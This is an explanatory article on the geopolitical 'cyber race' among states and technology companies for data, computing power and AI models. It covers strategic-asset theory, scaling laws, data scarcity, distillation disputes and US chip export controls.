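# The "Cyber Race" Between States and Technology Platforms for Data and AI Supremacy

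## What is the "cyber race", and who is in it?

The "cyber race" is a loose name for the competition among powerful states and large technology companies for data, computing power and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the term usually believe that whoever leads will hold economic, military and political power over everyone else. They also tend to claim that data and AI capability are strategic resources, that the competition is a race with a fairly predictable course, and that it pushes companies and armed forces into using AI before it is safe.

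"Cyber" here means the whole digital domain, including networks, data centres, chips, software and the information that passes through them. Hacking is only one part of it. *The Cyber Cold War* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, uses the prefix just as broadly to describe a rivalry over algorithms, sensors and data. "Cyber race" has no settled definition, and most writers say "AI race" or "AI arms race" instead. Those terms usually bring to mind governments, but companies also compete, sometimes with governments. The economists Rikap and Lundvall name both in a chapter title, "A Global Race Between Giant Corporations and Nation States".

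### How the idea took hold

In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told a group of students and journalists that AI was the future, and added: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Three days later Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. China had set itself the goal, that same year, of leading the world in AI by 2030. By the time CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) appeared, Putin's view was commonplace in the world's capitals and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. (CNAS, an American think tank, considered the arms-race story a mistaken view of the risks.)

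The language has changed little since. On 23 July 2025, the US government released a plan titled "Winning the AI Race", according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. In the plan, as quoted by S&P Global, President Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In September 2026, Trump was still claiming that whoever stays ahead in AI will win the world, according to *The AI Race Will Decide the World's Future* (2026), a Hindi-language report in the Indian newspaper Patrika. These statements are good evidence that leaders hold this belief, but they do very little to show that it is true.

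*The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article by Nicolas Miailhe in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, opens with Putin's and Musk's remarks and supplied some of the vocabulary for the rivalry. Miailhe, co-founder of The Future Society, a group concerned with the governance of new technologies, used "digital empires" to mean associations between multinational companies and the states that support or control them and that financed the basic science on which the companies built. He wrote that older empires ruled a wide territory, kept the centre above the regions it administered, and pursued a political project through economic, institutional and ideological influence. He thought AI might bring this pattern back because it rewards scale and so could concentrate economic, military and political power in a few hands, although many people had expected digital technology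 to decentralise economies.

Miailhe expected the American and Chinese empires to dominate. Europe would have to redouble its investment or settle for alliances that amounted to "cyber-vassalization", in which it would receive protection and technology from a stronger power but become dependent on it. He saw Africa as a battleground under threat of "cyber-colonization". In a March 2018 agreement that illustrates this threat, Zimbabwe's government arranged to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up, which would use the faces to improve its software and supply Zimbabwe with facial recognition in return.

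Both fears have lasted. Confrontations Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025) describes American AI as turning the European Union into a dependent ally, and Okolo's *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (2026) describes China and the United States competing for influence in Africa. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* criticises the imperial comparison, objecting that people who use "empire" as a synonym for centralised, overwhelming rule can get real empires wrong. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, gives a milder description in which almost no state can be self-sufficient in AI, so nearly all of them live with "managed dependency", choosing their suppliers, spreading the risk and bargaining over terms. That seems to describe a country courted by two rival powers better than "colony"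 does, at least where its government has something to bargain with.

The other founding text of 2018 was *AI Nationalism*, by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. He predicted that progress in machine learning (software that learns from examples) would destabilise relations between states in three ways. It would create vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, produce new weapons and new forms of cyberattack, and speed up science, so that one country might, for example, build the first viable fusion reactor. He predicted that governments would respond by protecting their own AI industries. He listed nine measures they could take, including funding research, blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies, and expected them to move towards the more drastic ones.

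Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech for a competition in which the value of what each side creates depends partly on how strong it is relative to a competitor. By that definition, a state can improve its AI every year and still be losing. He did not welcome what he forecast, because he considered nationalism a dangerous path and wanted AI to become a global public good.

### Three contests under one name

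Describing the "cyber race" as a single race conflates three contests with different prizes: one between states, one between companies, and one between states and companies.

Politicians usually use "cyber race" to mean the contest between states, with the United States and China as the main rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses a standard argument from international relations. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each cares about its strength relative to the others, even if it has no wish to dominate. AI affects that strength because automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, and a state could use military AI to dominate its rivals. Switaj and Ping (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, name four fronts: computing infrastructure, data, talent and research, and governance.

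States can also try to hold each other back. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) built a qualitative model of the points where a country can speed up its own AI growth or damage an adversary's. These points include specialised chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers, and the methods range from diplomacy and economic pressure to physical attack. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has targeted data centres with drones.

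In the strongest version, winning the race would give a state enough of a lead to impose its will on all the others. A more modest aim is what Clancy and Naugle call AI sovereignty, the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. A country could have a good deal of that without being ahead of any other. Governments seldom specify which of the two they want. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that no government or company in the race has a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

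The commercial contest is between platforms, which here means large technology companies whose services many others depend on, including specialist AI laboratories. In 2018 Hogarth counted seven that mattered: Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook in the United States, and Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba in China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, now names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. Only Google is on both lists, though Hogarth did mention OpenAI as a non-profit that might help turn AI into a public good.

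These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, puts the expected AI spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 at about $700 billion. Winning could mean having the most capable model, making the most profit, or supplying the technology everyone else builds on, and a company could do one of these without the others. American companies lead in capability, but Bradford reports that more applications worldwide are built on Chinese models, because Chinese companies let anyone download their models while American companies generally keep theirs closed. Some in the industry are aiming for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field. Many leaders of the top laboratories expect the methods behind recent progress to keep working, and if they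 do, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

States and companies are competing over who sets the safety rules, who may use the data, and what an army may do with a model it did not build. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. A government wins this kind of contest if companies comply even when doing so hurts them, and loses if it cannot do without the company it is trying to control. Weaker states may face a more direct threat because, as Segal points out, a company in a dispute over tax or regulation could cut them off from data, computing power or models.

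One event can be a victory in one contest and a defeat in another. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for £400 million in 2014. The purchase strengthened Google against its commercial rivals and brought a leading laboratory under American ownership. Britain kept the offices and the researchers but lost the independent company that Hogarth considered its best candidate for a national champion. He asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale.

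Companies also invoke the contest between states in disputes with their own governments. Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case senators proposed splitting up the company. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, regards such arguments against antitrust as cynical. They work only if listeners equate an American company's position with America's.

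### What goes into an AI model

All three contests turn on the same ingredients: data, computing power (usually shortened to "compute") and algorithms.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by starting with random parameters and having a computer adjust them. To train a language model, roughly speaking, the computer uses the model to assign a probability to every word that might come next in a passage of text. It then changes each parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its output, and tasks with results that a computer can check, such as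 mathematics and programming.

Data are the passages of text, along with images, computer code, recordings and records of what people do online. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that carries out the adjustments. Algorithms are the recipe: how the parameters fit together, and how an error becomes a correction. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training a language model connects the quantities:

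computing operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of data quadruples the computation. Performance has risen at predictable rates as models, data sets and compute have grown, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. This has given companies good reason to pay for more chips, since they can roughly estimate the improvement in advance.

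Better algorithms and ample computing power can partly replace data. The Centre for Public Impact's *Mapping the future* (2017) quotes Miailhe as saying in January 2017 that the "real fuel" behind AI's rise was the new abundance of data, in combination with cloud computing and better machine learning. The year before, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go after learning from 30 million moves by human experts. About eighteen months after that match, AlphaZero used a better algorithm and plenty of computing power to learn only by playing against itself, and it beat AlphaGo as well as the best chess and shogi programs. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can generate endless games and always determine who won. No such rules settle whether a medical diagnosis or a diplomatic letter is right, so developers still need records from the world for tasks like those.

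Every list of what the rivals want includes talent, because people develop the algorithms. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research. He also thought countries such as Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could still afford enough compute to compete head to head with the United States and China, since it cost the leading companies hundreds of millions of dollars. That view is now out of date. The $700 billion that Bradford reports for four companies in one year is more than ten times the £45 billion that Hogarth gave as Britain's annual defence budget.

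A finished model is a file of numbers. Its developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model, as most American companies do with their best models, or publish the file so that anyone can download and run it. Published models are called "open-weight" ("weights" is another word for parameters). Even when a model is closed, a rival can collect its answers and use them as training data, a technique known as distillation.

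### Positions in late 2026

As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Models at or near this level are called "frontier models". Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are also among the largest spenders on AI, and Nvidia designs the leading chips. American companies control most of the world's AI compute.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and are some months behind the American frontier. Private investment in AI in the United States was nearly twelve times China's in 2024, although Bradford notes that massive Chinese state support makes up part of the difference. She considers Chinese start-ups especially good at applied AI and at selling it on a large scale.

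Europe is far behind in AI models. Segal reports that the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. Europe's strengths are robotics, chipmaking equipment, the most advanced of which is made by ASML, and regulation, where the European Union's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive binding law on AI. Bradford thinks Europe is unlikely to rival the United States and China in large language models and should concentrate on using AI across its industries.

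The Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are in a similar position, and Segal groups them with the European Union as "middle AI powers". Each hopes to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent, and hopes that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. Segal doubts this will be enough if frontier models keep needing colossal amounts of energy and capital, and he expects the gap to widen further if AI begins to speed up its own development. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that military spending and the desire for technological independence may soon improve the chances of countries outside the leading pair.

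## Is data a strategic resource?

People often compare data to oil, and many countries, including China and the United States, now regulate it as something a rival could take. Whether data deserves that treatment depends on what "strategic" means, and officials often use the word for anything important.

### A test for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a narrower definition. They call an asset strategic if companies and separate branches of the armed forces, each acting in its own interest, will neglect the national interest in it, so that the top of government has to step in. They sum this up in a rough formula:

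strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever causes it, such as the benefit other companies get from one company's research. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation more than its rivals (it does not refer to state ownership).

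Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy machine guns, so a government has no externality to correct. Published basic science has a large externality because its discoverers capture little of the benefit, but rivals benefit too, since they can read the same journals. Ding and Dafoe give the formula no units and intend it to help diagnose which assets are strategic.

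They concentrate on three kinds of externality, which they call logics. In the cumulative logic, early investment builds up an advantage that newcomers struggle to overcome. Chinese defence companies still lag behind the leading makers of aircraft engines, even with government support, because research is expensive and the learning curve is steep. In the infrastructure logic, an asset improves a whole economy or military, but no single company or military branch gains enough to invest as much as the nation would want. American railways improved the whole economy between 1850 and 1890 by letting workers move, factories grow and wholesalers send food across the country. In the dependency logic, a country relies on a few suppliers for something it cannot easily replace. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, which a British naval blockade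 kept from reaching Germany in the First World War.

Oil meets all three criteria. A few large producers dominate the industry, oil-powered machines improve almost every part of an economy and a military, and an embargo can do terrible damage, as it did to Japan in 1941, when the country relied on the United States for 80% of its oil. If data were the new oil, it should meet the criteria about as well.

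Data is a very broad category, though, and Ding and Dafoe describe what can happen when a government calls a broad category strategic. In 1986 the United States called the entire machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries, even though many machine tools were standard products that several countries made. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which had been reducing American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on the few types that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics.

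### The case for data

The best-known version of the oil comparison comes from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. *Messier than Oil*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, quotes his line that "China is the new Saudi Arabia". According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), Lee thought successful AI needed a great deal of data, computing power, and strong but not necessarily elite engineers. If good engineers are enough and anyone can buy computing power, the country with the most data should have the advantage. China has 1.4 billion people, an extensive surveillance system, and a government with access to companies' data. The assumption about computing power is now weak because American export controls limit which chips China can buy.

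A second argument concerns a loop between users and data. People who use a search engine or online shop leave records of their searches, clicks and purchases. The company trains its models on those records, the service improves, and more people use it and leave more records. Ding and Dafoe say that platforms such as Facebook and Amazon "appear to benefit" from this cumulative logic. Their caution seems right, because a company can also keep its lead through money, habit or a famous name, and these causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The loop keeps competitors out only if additional users still improve the service noticeably. It also benefits companies more directly than countries. Facebook, for example, collects much of its data from people outside the United States.

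*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) is better evidence because it measures how access to data affected companies, in this case Chinese makers of facial recognition software. A company that wins a contract to analyse police surveillance video can use the video, or an algorithm it trained on the video, in products for shops and other private customers. In one 2018 contract, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province asked for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

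Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial recognition companies, of which 1,095 had won at least one government contract. They could not see how much video each company received, so they used the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that local authorities had bought as a proxy. They classed a public security agency's contract as "data-rich" if the agency's prefecture was above the median on this measure. They measured each company's output by counting the software products it registered with the government, and trained a neural network to separate commercial products from those made for the state.

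The economists used a "triple-differences" design because the police may choose companies that were going to do well anyway, which would make a simple comparison of companies with and without contracts misleading. They compared each company's output before and after its first public security contract, compared companies that received contracts at different times, and then compared the change after data-rich contracts with the change after data-scarce ones.

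Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. It also led to 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. Before the contracts, the two groups of companies did not differ significantly in output or growth. The estimates also held when the economists accounted for company age, funding and earlier output, changed the definition of data-rich, or counted only major releases.

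This is good evidence that government data can help an AI industry, but the data explains only part of a contract's effect. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same period, after allowing for the general trend. By this estimate, the richer data accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract. Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable case, because the police have far more video of faces than any company could collect. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* describes surveillance data as a subsidy to Chinese companies, but finds that institutional and technical obstacles make government data harder to share in other sectors.

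### Where the oil comparison fails

Data is what economists call non-rival, because any number of developers can train on the same data set without using it up, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. This increases one of Ding and Dafoe's factors, the externality, since one data set can benefit many organisations (the companies in China gained because they could use police video twice). But it reduces another, nationalization, since a foreign competitor with a copy gains just as much. Owning a lot of data therefore confers little advantage unless the holder can stop others from copying it.

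Data is also specific to a task. Refined oil can fuel a tractor or a tank, but footage of shoppers does not help a program find tumours. Comparing the total amount of data in two countries is therefore a poor way to predict which will build the better system for a particular purpose.

The third difference is that each extra helping of the same data is worth less than the one before. For language models, researchers have measured by how much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, reports on more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted their results to a formula, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they then built:

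L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of word fragments, or "tokens", in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

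Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The table gives the loss if its developers had found twice as much text of the same kind and kept the model the same size, using the original constants and the corrected ones from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E, A, α | 1.6934, 406.4, 0.3392 | 1.8172, 482.01, 0.3478 |
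| B, β | 410.7, 0.2849 | 2085.43, 0.3658 |
| Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss with 2.8 trillion tokens | 1.895 | 1.957 |
| Reduction from doubling the text | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Reduction if text were unlimited | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Doubling a model's training text from 1.4 trillion to 2.8 trillion tokens also doubles the computation, and it lowers the model's prediction error, or loss, by about 1%. The starting loss of 1.974 is equivalent to choosing each token from about 7.2 equally likely options, and the extra text reduces that number to 7.1. For a developer with the same model but only a tenth of the text, doubling the text would lower the loss by about 1.9%, so extra data helps developers with less data more.

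Data still matters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, on a wide range of tests after training on four times as much text with the same amount of computation. Small reductions in loss can also accompany useful improvements in ability. The formula covers only more text of the same kind, so it can't be used to estimate what a company would gain from a kind of data it has never had.

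Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper and found that its published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early because of an error in its settings. The published formula implied that a model like Chinchilla needed about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one gives about 20, the ratio they had used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the inputs and found that the main results survived sizable errors. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the 2022 paper's methods.

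Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a more basic problem when they used four published sets of training runs to search for versions of the formula that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method had picked. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of how efficiently a developer could reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. The worked example also extrapolates well beyond the runs used to fit the formula, so its exact percentages are unreliable. Diminishing returns are more certain, because any formula of this form with positive exponents has them, but how quickly they set in is disputed.

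### Military data

CSET's *Messier than Oil* examines whether China's abundance of data could help it build AI weapons faster than the United States, and concludes that access to commercial data is unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations. Military data depends on the environment, and developers can transfer little from commercial data or models. For example, traffic data from civilian cars would not help a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes, according to *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report.

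According to CSET, the advantage for any one application goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. That is largely a matter of organisation. Goldman and Grossman (2026), one of them a strategist at the US National Security Agency, similarly argue that armed forces are in "the wrong race" when they hurry to deploy AI, and should compete instead on their ability to collect and process data, build models from it and get those models into military systems.

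Taddeo, Kot and Nebe argue that defence institutions can and should use battlefield data to develop AI. An army at war collects video, radar returns and radio signals that no exercise fully reproduces, and an enemy cannot simply download them. But separate services may be slow to share this data. According to Ding and Dafoe, the German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s without telling the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Labelled battlefield data could easily go unshared too, because the service that pays to prepare it gets only some of the benefit.

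### When public text runs out

According to the Chinchilla results, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about ten times as much text. The supply of human writing grows far more slowly. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for quality and for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, the research group that published both forecasts, gives a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The 2024 paper expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen earlier if companies train models on far more text than the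 Chinchilla ratio recommends, which makes a model of a given ability smaller and cheaper to run.

A shortage of public text favours neither the United States nor China, because developers in both countries can collect most of the same web pages, but it makes other data more valuable. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity (too little data), quality (too few good examples of a skill) and coverage (no examples of a skill). Forethought thinks limits on quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from training on more text. Overall progress has kept up because developers found other methods, especially reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it does on the tasks it attempts.

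Synthetic data, which AI models generate, can replace some human text. Forethought notes that models often learn less from it than from human writing, and that training on synthetic data alone often works less well than training on a mixture of the two. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as with AlphaZero's games against itself.

Gaps in what the data covers are harder to fix. The web is full of finished spreadsheets and programs but contains few step-by-step records of how people built them. Companies now pay for those records. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks for AI. Forethought suggests that automating AI research might require recording researchers' screens. A platform whose AI agents carry out tasks for millions of customers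 could also learn from records of what worked, if its terms allow it. This might strengthen the old loop in which users' data improves a product and attracts more users, because the record of a completed task contains much more information than a click.

Data for training robots is even scarcer. The web contains very little that a robot can use to learn how hard to grip an object or how to operate a particular factory machine. A country with many factories could have an advantage, but only if their owners record the work in a usable form and share it.

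A large store of data may be only a temporary advantage. Forethought expects that AI may eventually invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does, which could let developers collect the data for most jobs within months. But if AI continues to need as many examples as it does now, records of skilled work will remain scarce and valuable for years.

### Copying what a model has learned

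A developer can also work around a shortage of good data through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model is contested.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The prompts focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, and some asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional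 committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal on security law.

If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens (a guess, as Anthropic gives no figure), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Because that share is so small, the exchanges must be attractive for the quality and coverage of their answers rather than their quantity.

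That summer, the dispute became one between governments. American officials accused Moonshot of copying American technology to make its Kimi K3 model and threatened sanctions. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. On 27 July, Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (The Straits Times, 2026). *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reported that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models.

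China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. China promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

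Both sides agree that distillation is common but disagree about whether it was permitted here and how much it contributed. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata, signs in their infrastructure and, in some cases, industry partners' observations. Outsiders cannot inspect those records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls. Its figures are decent evidence of large-scale querying, but they do not establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Anthropic's claim that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models could be true but is much harder to verify than the querying.

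A company can keep its training data secret and still lose part of the data's value through the answers it sells, which is what matters for Ding and Dafoe's test. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

### How governments treat data

Chinese policy comes closest to treating data as an economic resource. In 2020 the leadership listed data as a factor of production, a basic input to the economy, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. A December 2022 policy separated the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products based on it, so that organisations could trade data without first settling who owned it. A National Data Administration followed in 2023, and since January 2024 Chinese companies have been able to record qualifying data as an asset in their accounts. These measures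 make sense under the infrastructure logic, because if agencies and companies hold data that others could use, a government can create value by helping it circulate.

The United States has concentrated on keeping data away from rivals. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The thresholds include the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. The main worries are espionage and blackmail, though the executive order behind the rule also mentioned that rivals could use such data to improve their AI. The rule addresses a clear externality, since a data broker can profit from selling the movements of soldiers' phones while the country bears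 the risk.

Data localisation laws require companies to store certain data inside a country. Russia has applied one to its citizens' personal data since 2015, and India's central bank has applied one to payment data since 2018. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 covers personal and "important" data that operators of critical infrastructure collect. Such laws can make it easier for local authorities to access the data and harder for foreign ones. They do much less for a country's AI industry. Storing data locally does not clean it, label it or give local developers the right to use it, and the restrictions can stop local companies from combining their data with a foreign partner's.

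### Which kinds of data pass the test

| Kind of data | Importance | Externality | Does one nation keep the benefit or bear the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | High | Small, since developers collect it without help | No, rivals can copy it | Fails |
| Ordinary consumer records | Moderate, mostly for the service that collected them | Some, through the user loop | Partly | Mostly fails |
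| Government records such as surveillance video | High for a few applications | Large, since one data set serves many products | Yes, while access is restricted | Passes for those applications |
| Records of skilled work | High and rising | Modest, since companies already pay for them | Partly, because of distillation | Borderline |
| Battlefield data | High for particular weapons and sensors | Large, since services may not share | Yes, while it stays secret | Passes |
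| Sensitive personal data in bulk | High for espionage | Large, since sellers do not bear the risk | Yes | Passes, as something to protect |

The ratings are judgements, and the rating for records of skilled work is the most likely to change. These records are probably the most valuable data for frontier models now, but companies have good reason to pay for them without a government's help. They would become more clearly strategic if one country's platforms gained a lasting lead from their agents' records and could stop rivals from distilling the models trained on them.

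Lee's comparison of China with Saudi Arabia treats data as a single substance, like oil, that a country can have more or less of. The comparison fails on that reading because much of a country's data is ordinary consumer data with little use outside the service that collected it. But China's police video gave its facial recognition companies an advantage. A government that wanted to repeat that success would need to find another field in which it holds data that companies need and cannot collect themselves, which might include medical records.

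## What power does a lead in computing and AI models give?

Developers anywhere can copy most data, but they cannot download chips, so computing power is a more promising source of lasting advantage. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the AI race into three levels: compute, models, and applications. A country can be far ahead on one level and tied or behind on another.

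### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the AI chip market, but it does not manufacture the chips it designs. Google, its main competitor, also designs chips and rents them out through the cloud. Both companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes an estimated 90% of the most advanced logic chips (which calculate rather than store data).

TSMC builds the chips in layers on silicon discs called wafers. It prints the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to high-speed memory. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), suppliers of memory and packaging have struggled to keep up with demand. A data centre operator then connects thousands of chips and supplies them with electricity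 and cooling. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 now.

A government with authority over one of the irreplaceable companies can interrupt the whole supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, can refuse ASML an export licence. American law also covers many chips that foreign companies make with American software or equipment, so the US government can restrict TSMC's sales to Chinese customers.

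*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the American think tank IAPS, compares compute with oil because both are scarce, concentrated, controllable and highly useful. The comparison suits chips much better than data, and chips clearly fit what Ding and Dafoe call the dependency logic. But a chip embargo works more slowly than an oil embargo. A country uses up its oil reserves in months, whereas the chips it has already installed keep working for years. Cutting off chips therefore mostly limits how much computing power a rival can add.

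### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later to cover them.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and it allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

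Under these rules, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Since 19 November 2026, remote access to large numbers of restricted chips has counted as an export and needed a licence. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off their Chinese customers. The US announced the change in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes the administration as divided over how to regulate chip sales.

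Enforcement has had gaps. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on how officials handled an inquiry into Megaspeed, a suspected case of diversion through Singapore.

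The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is around a million chips, on the rough assumption that each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

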